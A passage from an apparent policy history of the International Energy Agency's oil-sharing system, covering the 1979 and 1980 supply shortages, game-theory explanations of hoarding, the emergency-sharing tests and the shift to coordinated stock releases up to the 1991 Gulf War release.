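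Meanwhile, Koenig asked companies to send more oil. Company memoranda that Donovan obtained describe those conversations. Gulf normally bought 8 to 10 per cent of its summer supplies for Sweden on the spot market, but told Koenig on 23 May that it might not do so that year. Sweden had just raised its price ceilings by $25 a ton, which Gulf considered too little to cover the cost of the extra oil. Exxon had told the US Senate in March that it was cutting supplies by the same percentage everywhere, but in June an Exxon executive explained that the company's Swedish subsidiary might refuse some of the oil it was offered if it could not sell that oil profitably.

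Carl Tham, then the Swedish energy minister, recalled that Shell had threatened to sell its spot oil in other European countries if Sweden did not allow higher prices, and that Sweden lost some cargoes. The government raised its price ceilings several times, after which enough oil arrived. In June, several large companies said they were willing to consider ways to help, but supplies were already improving.

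Price controls alone did not cause this kind of shortage. According to an agency study that GAO cited, 18 of the agency's 21 members controlled prices between 1978 and 1982, and eight of them had no supply difficulties. The three with the most serious difficulties, actual or expected, did not let companies recover the full cost of replacing oil at spot prices. Italy, where prices were well below the European average, also had a worse shortage than most of its neighbours, and the shortage lasted into 1980.

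The companies had done more for the Netherlands in 1973 than they did for Sweden, rerouting their own oil to make up for the embargo. By 1979 they had less oil to reroute, because producers' long-term sales to the major companies had fallen from 75 per cent of internationally traded crude in 1973 to 42 per cent. Supplying Sweden would also have meant buying expensive oil and selling it at a loss, which no company had to do for the Dutch.

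### An American subsidy and a set of import ceilings

The United States had proposed the March pledge, but within three months it was paying companies to import more heating oil. Its stocks of middle distillates, which include heating oil and diesel, were low, so the Energy Department offered importers a credit of $5 a barrel from 1 May to 31 August.

The US credit for distillate imports gave sellers a reason to send fuel to America instead of Europe. A US briefing paper, quoted in the published notes to Peter Tarnoff's *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, reported that OECD officials "howled". The European Commission accused Washington of shifting its difficulties onto Europe. The US energy secretary, James Schlesinger, was criticised for not warning his colleagues about the credit when he attended the agency's meeting on 21 and 22 May. According to Hansard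 (1979), Britain's energy secretary, David Howell, told Parliament on 21 June that the American government regretted the lack of consultation and had explained that the credit affected only a small part of its distillate trade.

The subsidy may have been defensive. Peter Borre of the US Energy Department told a senator there was some evidence that higher European prices had drawn fuel away from North America that spring. But another official there said the department had no evidence of this for distillates. Either way, the two sides of the Atlantic were bidding for the same oil, as importers had in 1973.

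The vague group target had worked poorly, so governments next tried setting import targets for each country. At the Tokyo summit in late June, President Carter committed the United States to importing no more than 8.9 million barrels a day in 1985. GAO found that American officials had prepared for Tokyo without taking account of what the IEA was already doing or considering. In December, the agency's ministers gave every member an import ceiling for 1980 and a goal for 1985. The American figure was 8.9 million barrels a day for both years. The ministers also lowered the group's 1985 goal from 26 million barrels a day to 24.6 million.

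Scott considered the national figures a breakthrough because governments had rejected such figures in 1977 and again in March 1979. The wording no longer said outright that the commitments were only political, and the Board was to review each country's results every quarter. Ministers also asked for a study of possible sanctions in the emergency system against countries that exceeded their 1980 ceilings. But the IEA's history classes the ceilings as political commitments, and in its first two decades the agency set ceilings for individual countries only for 1980.

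Most members probably had to do little to stay under the ceilings. Consumption fell by about 7.5 per cent in 1980, as higher prices and slower economic growth took effect. In May of that year ministers agreed that imports in 1985 should be about 4 million barrels a day below the goal they had set five months earlier. They also planned new ceilings in case the market tightened again, but interest in numerical limits soon faded. By 1983 ministers no longer mentioned them when they listed their commitments.

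### Did members break the treaty?

The treaty allowed almost everything that members did to worsen the 1979 shortage. When a shortage was too small to trigger oil-sharing, the treaty did not limit how much oil a country could buy, store or subsidise. It also gave some members a reason to buy, because the reserve requirement was still rising towards 90 days. But the group already held more than that, so the requirement can explain only part of the increase in stocks.

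Members that missed the 5 per cent target broke a political promise. The American subsidy went against the purpose of that promise, although the United States saved more oil than most members that year. The Board had deliberately made the promise non-binding, so a disappointed government could complain but had no legal claim.

Sweden had the better legal argument, because its shortfall was larger than Article 17 required and nothing in the basic 7 per cent test excluded a country whose own price policy had contributed to the loss. But the rules that required a vote to block help to a single member applied only after the Secretariat had found a qualifying loss, and it made no such finding. The other members could therefore leave the request unanswered without needing the votes to reject it. They also had a practical reason not to share, since they would have had to supply oil that Sweden could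 get by raising its prices. The shortage ended before anyone had to decide whether a member could lose its right to help through its own policies.

### A calmer response in 1980

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within days the war cut off about 3.8 million of the 17.5 million barrels a day that Gulf countries had been exporting. Turkey, Portugal, Spain, Japan and Italy were among the countries most affected. This time the Governing Board reacted almost at once. On 1 October members agreed to use stocks to cover the gap in the last quarter, and to urge public and private buyers to "refrain from any abnormal purchases on the spot market".

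Spot prices kept rising and by December had reached about $40 a barrel, a third more than a few months earlier. Ministers then extended the October measures into 1981 and made them more specific. Buyers with plenty of oil were to delay purchases and use their stocks. Governments could temporarily relax legal stock requirements, and members in effect gave up their right to insist that others keep 90 days of reserves. These changes removed one reason for companies to buy oil at any price.

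Ministers also arranged informal help for countries that were badly short of oil. The agency's executive director would identify these countries, consult governments and companies, and look for oil that could be sent. The arrangement had no sharing formula, and no one had the power to order deliveries. Members were open about wanting to prevent another request like Sweden's. GAO called it an informal sharing system, but the US State and Energy Departments disputed that description.

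Turkey was the main test. It had little money, low oil stocks and a closed pipeline. The agency tried to get help for it, but oil began to arrive through the pipeline in January 1981, before the agency had found a solution. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether other members would have given up much oil.

By then the worst was over for the group as well. The two shortages had begun in very different conditions:

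| | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports lost at first (million barrels a day) | About 5 | About 4 |
| Stocks at the start | Low | High |
| Main request to members | Consume 5 per cent less | Draw stocks and avoid abnormal spot purchases |
| What happened to prices | Crude roughly doubled during the year | Spot prices rose by a third, then eased in early 1981 |

Some observers gave the agency part of the credit for the better outcome in 1980. Others thought high company stocks mattered most, and also pointed to falling consumption and extra production by OPEC countries other than Iraq and Iran. Those two countries also began to export more again.

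Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave took a position between these two in a 1982 study quoted in the IEA's history. Refiners had full tanks, weak sales and high interest costs on stored oil, so they would probably have drawn down their stocks without being asked. But Badger and Belgrave thought governments had still helped by not bidding against each other and by showing that they would allow the use of emergency reserves. This account seems the most convincing, although nobody can measure how much the agreement lowered prices. Spot prices kept rising for two months after it, which suggests that its immediate effect was limited.

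The oil that members had rushed to store in 1979 also made the 1980 shortage easier for them. The October agreement asked companies to do something that already suited them, so it is weak evidence that members would have held back if the Iran-Iraq war had begun when their stocks were as low as in early 1979.

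## Why do importers hoard when all would gain from restraint?

Importers made the 1979 oil shortage worse by adding to their stocks during it. Each buyer had a sensible reason, because stored oil protects a country if its next shipment does not arrive. But buying oil to store raises its price, so other importers bear most of the cost.

### How hoarding raises the price

In the short run, people still have to drive to work and heat their homes, so the price of oil has to rise a long way before they use much less of it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.1, a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by only 1 per cent.

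When supply falls, the price rises until buyers want no more oil than there is. Oil that goes into storage is not available to consumers either, so it has the same effect as lost production:

Price rise (%) ≈ (supply lost (%) + extra stockbuilding (%)) ÷ elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.1, a 4 per cent loss of supply raises the price by about 40 per cent. If buyers also put 2 per cent of normal supply into storage, the rise is about 60 per cent.

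This linear approximation underestimates large changes. If the elasticity stays at 0.1 at every price, the rises are about 50 and 86 per cent. The real elasticity grows over time, as people insulate their houses and buy smaller cars.

In 1979 the world outside the communist countries was short of about 4 per cent of its oil, and stockbuilding by IEA members took roughly another 3 or 4 per cent. For a combined shortage of that size, the formula gives a price rise of 70 to 80 per cent, and the price of crude actually about doubled. This check is rough because the size of the shortfall was disputed and the elasticity of 0.1 is an assumption.

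A country that hoards pays only part of the cost of the price rise it causes. Suppose a group of countries imports all its oil, normally 100 units a day at $10 each. It loses 4 units a day, and the price rises to $14. One member, with 5 per cent of the group's imports, then buys an extra 0.1 units a day for storage, which raises the price by another 10 cents. The group is buying 96 units a day, so its import bill rises by $9.60 a day. The hoarding country pays about 48 cents of this, and the others pay about $9.12.

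The country also pays $1.41 for the stored oil, but it can use or sell that oil later. It gets all the extra security and bears only 5 per cent of the import cost it adds, so it will keep buying long after the group would want it to stop. A country with 40 per cent of the imports would pay $3.84 of the $9.60, so it has more reason to hold back. An oil company has less reason to hold back, because a higher price raises the value of the oil it already holds.

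### A prisoner's dilemma or a lack of trust?

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two ways to describe hoarding. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by hoarding whatever the others do. In an assurance game, it would rather show restraint, but only if it can be sure that the others will too.

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) tells the standard story behind the first game. A prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If neither confesses, each gets thirty days in prison, and if both confess, each gets a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend a year in prison instead of thirty days.

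The table applies both games to two oil importers, A and B. It shows A's scores, where higher is better, and B's scores follow the same pattern. The prisoner's dilemma scores are Keohane's, and the assurance game scores are illustrative.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's score in a prisoner's dilemma | A's score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Restrain | Hoard | 1 | 1 |
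| Hoard | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Hoard | Hoard | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains a point by hoarding whatever B does. In the assurance game, A gains a point by restraining itself if B does the same, but loses one if B hoards. With these scores, A should restrain itself if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. If restraining alone scored 0 instead of 1, A would have to be at least two-thirds sure. Countries may therefore hoard even if they would all prefer mutual restraint, if they would lose enough by restraining themselves alone.

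The arithmetic for the country with 5 per cent of imports looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because holding back saves it only 48 cents whether or not the others hold back. But the value of the stored oil depends on what the others do. If they are filling their tanks, oil will probably become more expensive and harder to find, so buying early makes sense. If they are not, the price may soon fall and leave the hoarder with oil it bought at a higher price. That risk could be enough to make restraint the better choice for some countries.

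What governments wanted from each other is better evidence of which game they were playing than how they behaved in 1979, because countries can end up hoarding in both games. Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman, of the research institute Resources for the Future, examined this in the mid-1980s in *International Planning for Future Oil Crises*. They thought the larger importers were willing to cooperate if, and only if, they could count on enough cooperation from the rest, which is an assurance game. But most of those governments had no plans for effective taxes or quotas on oil use, so Bohi and Toman suspected that some hoped to leave the work to the United States. They suspected the smaller members even more, because a small country's cuts would hurt its own economy and hardly affect the world market. The agency probably had some members that would cooperate if enough others did and some that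 hoped to leave the work to others.

### What information, repetition and a trigger can change

In an assurance game, good information may be enough to prevent hoarding. If importer A can see that importer B is not filling its tanks, A's best choice is to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, A's best choice is still to hoard, so information helps only if B can also see what A is doing and respond to it.

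If two countries expect to face more shortages together, each can respond later to what the other does now. Suppose each will restrain itself until the other hoards, and will then hoard in every later crisis. If A hoards now, it scores 4 instead of 3, but it scores only 2 in each later crisis. Restraint is the better choice if A gives each crisis more than half the weight of the one before. Keohane describes a milder strategy, tit for tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied. A player using it begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. If both players follow it, they cooperate throughout.

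Oil crises may be many years apart, and a minister who hoards today may be out of office before the next one. Keohane's argument partly addresses this problem. Governments bargain over energy, trade and money all the time, so a country that cheats on oil may suffer for it in other negotiations. Governments can also stop cooperating during a crisis if they find that others are cheating. In an assurance game, repetition builds trust if countries have cooperated before and erodes it if they have hoarded. After 1979, importers had good reason to expect each other to hoard.

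A trusted trigger is a public signal that everyone must now act. In an assurance game, this signal can be enough if each country believes the others will obey. A prisoner's dilemma also requires a rule that removes the gain from hoarding. Under the I.E.P. Agreement's sharing formula, a country that bought an extra barrel had to hand over one more barrel or could claim one fewer. If such a rule cuts the score for being the only hoarder from 4 to 2, A prefers restraint whenever B restrains itself, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Keohane makes a similar point about prisoners in the Mafia, who keep quiet because they expect the organisation to kill anyone who confesses.

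Triggering a sharing system can also frighten buyers. Stuart Gottlieb's *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation* quotes an earlier study by Kapstein, which found that the Governing Board turned down Sweden's request in 1979 because it feared that starting the sharing system "might cause panic and hoarding". Buyers could have taken the start of sharing as proof that the shortage was serious, which would have given them a reason to buy as much as possible before the rules took effect.

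### Why countries rely on each other's stocks

Releasing stocks, by contrast, lowers the price. With an elasticity of 0.1, a release equal to 1 per cent of normal supply lowers the price by about 10 per cent of its pre-crisis level. Every importer benefits, including those that hold no stocks. A country with 5 per cent of the imports gets only 5 per cent of the saving from its release, but it has paid for all the storage. Countries are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay. *Is There an Optimal Strategic Oil Reserve for Each Country?* (Yang and Cong, 2014) uses game theory to explain why countries that act separately tend to hold too little.

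Another importer might even buy the released oil and store it. In 1984 the US energy secretary, Donald Hodel, complained that if the United States drew on its reserve while its allies kept theirs, "we'd be making a partial gift to them". The Americans wanted other members to build larger stocks and release them early in a crisis, but most did not want to pay for this. West Germany and Japan had large reserves, but they had no oil of their own and wanted to keep their stocks as a last resort. They preferred to start by cutting consumption, which the Americans thought governments would do badly.

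The agency still let each country choose between drawing down stocks, restraining demand and switching fuels. Bohi and Toman thought this was too vague and proposed a trade. The United States would release oil quickly, and the others would commit to visible cuts through taxes or quotas. Each side would do what it already preferred, and could hold back if the other failed to act. But a government could still cheat by offsetting a public oil tax with hidden subsidies.

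Free-riding also has limits. Bohi and Toman cited studies that found larger stocks were worthwhile for the United States, West Germany and Japan even if no other country built any. The allies also had a reason to avoid policies that made the American reserve less effective, because they would suffer as a result.

The treaty deals with only part of the problem. It requires members to hold reserves, so they cannot leave all the storage to others, but it does not oblige them to release any oil when the shortfall is below the 7 per cent trigger.

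### Keohane's explanation of the agency

After the Second World War, the United States was strong enough to organise much of the Western economy. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane asks whether governments can still cooperate once no single state is so dominant. Like more pessimistic theorists, he assumes that governments are rational and selfish, but he argues that they can still cooperate.

His argument begins by distinguishing harmony from cooperation. In harmony, each country's policy already suits the others, so nobody has to change anything. When policies conflict, governments need to cooperate by adjusting them to each other. Oil importers all wanted cheap and secure oil, but they were not in harmony, because each country's way of getting it harmed the rest.

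In Keohane's theory, an international institution can help governments cooperate even if it cannot enforce its rules. It makes agreements easier to reach, gives governments better information about each other, and sets a standard of behaviour, so a country that breaks a promise damages its reputation. This works best in a small group whose members can watch each other closely. It also helps if some of the benefits go only to members. Only IEA members could claim oil under the sharing system, although other importers would also gain if it deterred an embargo.

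Keohane (1982), in *International agencies and the art of the possible*, argued that the International Energy Agency's more important job was to help governments agree, and he did not regard the unused sharing formula as proof that the agency had failed. In informal talks in 1979 and 1980, its staff tried to persuade governments and companies to use less oil, spread shortages fairly and manage stocks sensibly. Keohane thought such work could increase cooperation "at the margin".

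Keohane acknowledged that cooperation through the agency had not worked in 1979. In a passage Gottlieb quotes, he wrote that the industrial countries had "inflicted on themselves one of the most disastrous events in their economic history". But he thought that in 1980 the agency's monitoring and calm advice might have done as much as any other measure to hold prices down.

### American power and the oil market

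Gottlieb thinks this is too generous and argues that importers cooperate over something as vital as oil only if a strong country leads them. The United States led them in two earlier crises. When Egypt closed the Suez Canal in 1956, President Eisenhower arranged for American oil and extra tankers to supply Western Europe, but he held the plan back until Britain and France agreed to withdraw their troops from Egypt. In 1967, when Arab producers stopped their exports, American crude exports rose from 1.5 million barrels a year to 26 million, and supplies to the industrial countries were almost normal within two months.

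By 1973 the United States had little spare oil production capacity. Gottlieb argues that the other importers then had nobody to guarantee their supply, so each looked after itself. The IEA agreement was supposed to replace the American guarantee, but in 1979 the agency's members did not trust it, and the United States joined the scramble for oil.

The crises of 1956 and 1967 are weaker evidence for this theory than they seem. American oil filled much of the gap both times, so the allies had much less of a shortage to fight over. These cases show that spare oil can prevent hoarding, but not that a powerful country can make others hold back when it has no oil to offer them.

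Keohane's *The international energy agency* (1978) also describes the United States as the agency's most influential member, with an inner group of the Americans, the Germans and the agency's staff dominating its politics. *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* (Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf, 2011) notes that the agency still based much of its voting system on 1973 oil imports. Members defeated several attempts to change this in the 1990s. Using 2005 imports would have given South Korea and Spain many more votes, and the United States, Britain and Canada fewer.

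Neither theory easily explains why importers behaved so much better in 1980 than in 1979. The United States had not regained its spare capacity, the agency had the same treaty powers, and Gottlieb notes that it gave almost the same advice. Keohane could plausibly reply that governments had learned from 1979. Gottlieb gives most of the credit to the oil market, and full tanks probably explain more of the difference than either the agency or American power.

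Bohi and Toman expected other changes in the market to make panic buying less likely. By the mid-1980s, more oil was on sale for immediate delivery, and buyers could use futures contracts, which fix a price in advance, to guard against a sudden rise. A company that has fixed its price has less reason to fill its tanks. But futures contracts protect mainly against expensive oil, so a government that fears getting no oil at all still has a reason to hoard.

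## Could the sharing system have worked if it had been triggered?

The sharing rules could discourage hoarding only if governments believed they would receive the oil they were due. By 1993 the IEA had rehearsed oil sharing seven times but had never used it in a real shortage, so GAO (1993) still described it as uncertain to work.

The agency tested the system without moving any oil. It invented a shortage, worked out which countries owed oil to which, and asked companies what cargoes they would give up. It assumed that governments were willing to share, so the tests could reveal faults in the procedure but not whether governments would refuse to take part.

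### The first three tests

The first test ran in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976. According to GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program*, the IEA wanted to check its data procedures and try out its emergency organisation. Seven supply experts from oil companies acted as the industry group that would coordinate shipments. GAO considered the test generally successful but not fully realistic, because the national bodies that would manage each country's oil took no part. The test also showed that companies wanted to be sure their competitors would give up oil too, which could become a serious problem.

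A more comprehensive test followed in 1978. The agency called it a success, but the test left out the price companies would receive for their oil, which would strongly affect how much they offered.

The third test, in autumn 1980, went worse. Oil shipped between countries disappeared from the calculations, and the agency could not make the trade figures balance. GAO's 1985 report cites a US Energy Department assessment that the data system could not function then, and that balancing the figures arbitrarily might make the whole sharing system break down. Yet the department argued in its official comments to GAO in 1981 that the test had clearly shown the system to be workable. The Justice Department agreed, but GAO did not.

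### A blocked strait and $98 oil

All 21 members took part in the fourth test, which lasted eight weeks in May and June 1983. GAO's *Assessment Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) describes the scenario, which the agency set in 1981. A partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz halved supplies from the Persian Gulf, and sabotage cut Nigeria's by three-quarters. Members lost 16 per cent of their oil, or about 4.9 million barrels a day, far more than in any real disruption before then. Twelve members had to supply the other nine. The United States owed the most oil, and Japan had the largest claim.

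Sharing worked on paper. Companies removed half of the imbalance between members by changing their own shipping plans, and almost all the rest by offering cargoes through the agency. The United States owed 3.1 million tonnes, and its companies offered more than twice that. Some of these companies were "reporting companies", large oil companies that regularly worked with the agency, and the others were smaller importers and heavy industrial users of oil.

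| US companies | Net offers (million tonnes) | Offers matched with a buyer abroad (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Other companies | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Many of these offers were doubtful. One company made more than two-thirds of the offers from outside the reporting group. It offered more oil than it had imported in all of 1981, and it had not subtracted the supplies it would have lost in the scenario. It gave so little detail that the agency rejected its original offers and replaced them with new ones based on the agency's estimates. The US Energy Department had invited the smaller companies less than two weeks before the test began, although preparations had taken 17 months.

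The department had also reduced the American obligation. Two weeks into the test, it assumed that suppliers had cancelled most of the foreign oil on its way to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency stock. This lowered American imports on paper, which cut the country's obligation from 6.8 million tonnes to 3.1 million. Over two-thirds of the cancelled oil came from Britain, where the scenario had not disrupted production, and the British government refused to change its export figures to match. The 3.9 million tonnes of matched offers would have covered only 57 per cent of the original obligation.

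The United States planned to reduce its consumption entirely through higher prices. The Energy Department calculated that the price of oil would have to rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months to cut American use by 2.4 million barrels a day, or about 15 per cent. It expected national output to be 5 to 6 per cent lower as a result. It also assumed that nobody would build substantial stocks, although GAO warned that stockbuilding could absorb all the oil the country was supposed to give up.

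To arrive at the $98 price, the department assumed that other members would save only 1.7 million barrels a day through regulation and stocks, when the formula required them to save 2.7 million. If they had saved the full amount, the price would have stayed below $98, and Americans would not have cut their consumption enough. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Preparing for the next energy crisis* (1984) criticised the administration for relying on the market with no standby plan to reduce demand or allocate oil at home.

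### Could the agency trust its figures?

During the 1979 shortage, the agency could not tell whether members had lost 7 per cent of their oil. According to an agency analysis from 1980, forecasts of the oil available to members were too high by an average of 4.2 per cent between March 1979 and April 1980. An error of that size would make a real loss of 7 per cent look like one of about 3 per cent.

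The figures still did not agree in 1983. According to GAO, discrepancies in the trade data were about 1 per cent of the group's supply, but as much as 5 per cent for some members. An error of 5 per cent can turn a country that has to give up oil into one entitled to receive it. In the earlier three-country example, country C receives 4.5 units of oil a day and has to hand over 0.05. If its figures understated its supply by 5 per cent, it would instead be entitled to receive 0.10.

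Some discrepancies between countries' export and import figures were harmless, such as those caused by a cargo still at sea at the end of the month, which counts as an export but not yet as an import. Others came from counting oil twice, missing some traders, or losing track of cargoes that changed ships. The agency could see that two countries' figures disagreed, but only the countries could find out why, often by checking one cargo at a time. The American, Norwegian, British and Canadian data contained most of the large discrepancies. In the 1983 test, the US Energy Department left those in the American data for companies to sort out, because the data were commercially confidential. But it did not tell the companies about them, so nobody corrected them.

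Poor data mattered most when a loss was close to the trigger. A 1 per cent error could not have hidden the 16 per cent loss in the 1983 scenario, but it could have caused disputes over who owed how much.

### Why companies might not volunteer

A company that gave up oil could lose customers to a competitor that kept its own. The agency therefore wanted each member to have a fair-sharing programme, a set of rules for spreading the burden among the companies in that country. By 1985 every member except the United States had one or was setting one up. The United States had lost its means of spreading the burden when it abolished controls on oil prices and allocation in 1981.

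The US energy secretary told Congress in 1984 that a new programme was unnecessary. He thought the country was unlikely to owe any oil, and that if it did, companies could replace what they gave up by bidding for oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve or buying on the spot market. GAO pointed out that the government had not promised to release oil from the reserve when companies needed it. A company might also be outbid, or pay more for the replacement than it had received for its own oil. The spot market had dried up at times in 1979 and at the start of the Iran-Iraq war.

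In August and September 1984, GAO asked 17 American reporting companies whether they would volunteer oil, and 15 answered. Seven, with about 55 per cent of the reporting companies' crude imports, said they would not or probably would not without a new government measure, either a domestic allocation system or guaranteed access to the reserve. Six, with about 35 per cent, said they would or probably would. One was undecided, and one said it would probably not volunteer oil under any circumstances.

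Yet 11 of the 15 companies opposed a domestic allocation system. Most wanted the government to protect them from an unfair burden, and many saw the reserve as a better way to do this. The companies may have overstated their reluctance, because a company hoping for guaranteed oil had a reason to say it would not volunteer without a guarantee. Many also qualified their answers. But even a few refusals by large companies could have discouraged the rest from volunteering.

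The US president could order companies to supply oil if too few volunteered. But the law required these orders to serve many aims as far as practicable, including running refineries at full capacity and distributing oil fairly between regions. The Energy Department had no clear method for deciding how much each company should supply, so a company could challenge its order in court as unfair.

Oil companies' behavior in 1979 is more encouraging. Six of 19 US-based companies told GAO that they had divided their crude oil between American and foreign affiliates in much the way the treaty intended, although this left the United States with less. All six were large multinationals, so they had customers to supply in many countries. Smaller companies that sold mainly in America had less reason to share their oil this way.

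### Antitrust lawyers and the price of a cargo

American companies said they would not take part in sharing without the defence that Congress had given them against antitrust (competition) claims. That defence covered only actions under an approved plan, and the approved plan dated from 1976, before the IEA had settled how sharing would work. The Energy Department began drafting a more detailed plan in 1979 but had not finished it by 1985.

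Companies also wanted legal protection for ordinary deals that helped balance supplies. GAO considered this dangerous because the same law could excuse a company for breaking a contract. A company might drop one customer, sell the oil to another at a higher price, and claim it was helping the IEA.

US officials attended the industry's meetings to prevent collusion. In the 1983 test, up to four observers and a court reporter watched one or two American experts at the daily managers' meetings. The observers asked the experts to limit side conversations while matching cargoes, and Americans had to keep a log of what they discussed elsewhere. The industry group found the supervision burdensome but thought it had improved since 1980. Supervision would probably have slowed sharing without stopping it. A lapse in legal protection, however, could have kept the American companies from taking part.

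Price was harder to deal with. GAO reported in 1982 that, after the 1980 test, members agreed to consider including price in the next one to see how many deals it would delay or prevent. They could not agree how to do this, and the United States, West Germany and several large companies eventually opposed the idea, arguing that an artificial test would teach them nothing useful about a real emergency. The 1983 test therefore left out prices, so the companies that made the 8.1 million tonnes of American offers did not have to agree on a price with a buyer.

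The agency's decision that December to allow spot prices made real offers more likely. But the agency's arbitration centre could hear a case only if both sides agreed, and could take six months or longer to decide it. Members also had not agreed how to respond to a country that kept refusing oil as too expensive and let its unused claims build up from month to month. GAO suggested this problem might matter little in practice, since countries and companies in a severe crisis might care more about getting oil than about its price.

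### Would the market have shared the oil anyway?

In the 1980s the economists George Horwich, David Weimer and Rodney Smith objected that the world oil market already spreads a loss through higher prices. If an exporter cuts off one country, that country's refiners bid for cargoes that were going elsewhere. The price rises for everyone and all importers use a little less, so no country is likely to lose a much larger share of its oil than the others.

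Suppose the market price of oil is $45 a barrel, and a refiner in country A would pay up to $50 for another barrel while a refiner in country B would pay up to $40. A's refiner buys the barrel. But the sharing formula is based on past consumption, so it may give country B a claim to that barrel. If B's refiner has to pay $45, it doesn't want the oil. If it pays less, the seller loses the difference, and the barrel goes to the refiner who values it less.

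Sharing can also reward countries that control prices. If a country's price controls drive cargoes away, as Sweden's did in 1979, the resulting shortage may entitle it to oil from members that let prices rise. GAO listed other members' price controls among the factors that would determine whether the United States owed oil or could claim some. The 1983 pricing decision reduced this reward, because a country claiming oil might have to pay the spot price for it.

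Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* (1997) took the market argument further. If prices quickly spread a loss of supply across countries, even a very costly disruption might never reduce any one country's supply by 7 per cent, so sharing might never be triggered. The article also argued that the agency would hesitate to use emergency stocks if doing so might trigger sharing and members might then refuse to take part. It called on the agency to abolish the sharing rules and release stocks in response to market signals.

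Supporters wanted the system to do more than move oil efficiently. GAO's *U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1984) reports that American officials believed the agency could dampen price rises in an emergency and that membership gave the United States collective security. The founders had also hoped that sharing would weaken embargoes. A small importer with a claim on its neighbours' oil has less need to make political concessions to a producer. Sixteen of the 21 members in 1985 had defence treaties with the United States, so a fight over oil could also have damaged military alliances.

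These benefits depend on whether others believe the promise to share, and that promise could deter an embargo without sharing ever starting. Even Oil & Gas Journal accepted that the system had some value as a bluff against exporters, though less than in the 1970s, because exporters by then had more to lose from an embargo. The lack of another embargo like that of 1973 is therefore weak evidence that the system deterred one.

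The claim that sharing is unnecessary and the prediction that isolated shortages will not last both hold only if the spot market is liquid, meaning that a buyer can always find a cargo at some price. The oil market was much closer to this in 1997 than in 1979, when most crude still moved under contract or through companies' own networks and buyers sometimes could not find spot cargoes. A liquid market also weakens the case for sharing as protection against an embargo, because the embargoed country can buy elsewhere.

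The other objections apply whether or not spot cargoes are available. Governments can still submit bad figures and hold down prices, and companies can still worry about losing customers to competitors. A shortage of spot cargoes would increase that worry, because a company could not easily replace the oil it gave up. Companies would then be least willing to volunteer oil just when sharing was most useful, so its success would depend on governments ordering them to deliver. None of the four tests showed that the United States, which owed the most oil in the 1983 scenario, was ready to give such orders.

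## How did coordinated stock releases replace oil sharing?

While the agency was still rehearsing oil sharing, its members set up a second system, the coordinated stock release. Governments put emergency oil on the market together, and anyone can buy it. The agency doesn't have to work out which country owes oil to which, and nobody has to order a company to deliver. Members made five such releases before 2026.

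### The decisions of 1981 and 1984

The 1979 shortage did great damage without reaching the 7 per cent trigger, so members wanted a response to smaller losses. GAO's 1985 report describes firm options that the Secretariat suggested, such as having members set aside five of their 90 days of stocks for small disruptions or hold extra oil in a common pool. But extra stocks were expensive, and using existing ones would leave less for a bigger crisis.

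The Governing Board's decision of 10 December 1981 included none of these options. It requires the Board to meet promptly if a disruption of any size threatens serious economic damage. The Board can then choose from a list of measures, such as discouraging abnormal spot purchases, cutting consumption or using stocks, and each government decides how to carry them out. The US government said it understood the decision to commit no country in advance to any specific action.

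The United States then pressed for more emphasis on stocks, which can replace lost oil quickly and calm buyers before they start hoarding. Under the July 1984 decision, printed in the IEA's collected documents, the Board meets when its chairman determines that a significant loss of world oil supply has occurred or is imminent. Countries that can release stocks discuss how much oil would calm the market and what each could contribute. The Board considers their plans in making an overall decision, which requires every member to help restore the balance between supply and demand.

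That duty was weak because a member could cut consumption instead of releasing stocks. The decision listed "allowing market mechanisms to operate" as one way to cut consumption, so a government could argue that it was helping simply by letting prices rise. GAO described both decisions as agreements on procedure, and found that few governments besides the American one were willing to release stocks early in a crisis.

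Members can agree on a coordinated stock release within 24 hours, according to a pamphlet by the IEA (2011), while oil sharing could take up to 24 days to begin. Small errors in trade data matter less, because they no longer determine whether a country gives or receives oil. Countries outside the agency can also take part, which was useful in 1984 because France was not yet a member.

By relying on coordinated stock releases, members gave up the automatic start that the founders had considered essential after 1973. A release begins only if governments agree to it. A country short of oil also has no special claim on the released oil and must outbid other buyers for it. The IEA's history acknowledges the loss of the automatic start but argues that the general duty to act and the continued existence of the sharing system partly make up for it.

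In February 1995 the Board further lowered the priority of sharing, agreeing that even after a loss of 7 per cent it would normally consider stock releases and demand restraint first. The Secretariat would also take planned releases into account when judging whether a loss had reached the trigger, so a large release could be a reason not to start sharing. The treaty's sharing rules did not change.

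### The Gulf War release of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United Nations embargo that followed took 4.3 million barrels a day off the market. The average price of members' oil imports rose from about $16 a barrel in July to $34 in October. The Board met several times but released no stocks, because other producers and company stocks were covering the loss. It regarded a shortage of oil, rather than a high price, as the reason to act.

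On 11 January 1991 members unanimously adopted a plan to provide 2.5 million barrels a day if war broke out. The executive director, Helga Steeg, activated it on 17 January, the day the air campaign against Iraq began. Unlike the 5 per cent pledge of 1979, the plan gave every country its own figure. Finland, France and Iceland took part although they were not members.

| Country | Total (thousand barrels a day) | From stocks | From lower consumption | From fuel switching or extra production |
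|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,125 | 1,125 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 350 | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 187 | 169 | 18 | 0 |
| Italy | 130 | 74 | 24 | 32 |
| France | 126 | 59 | 58 | 9 |
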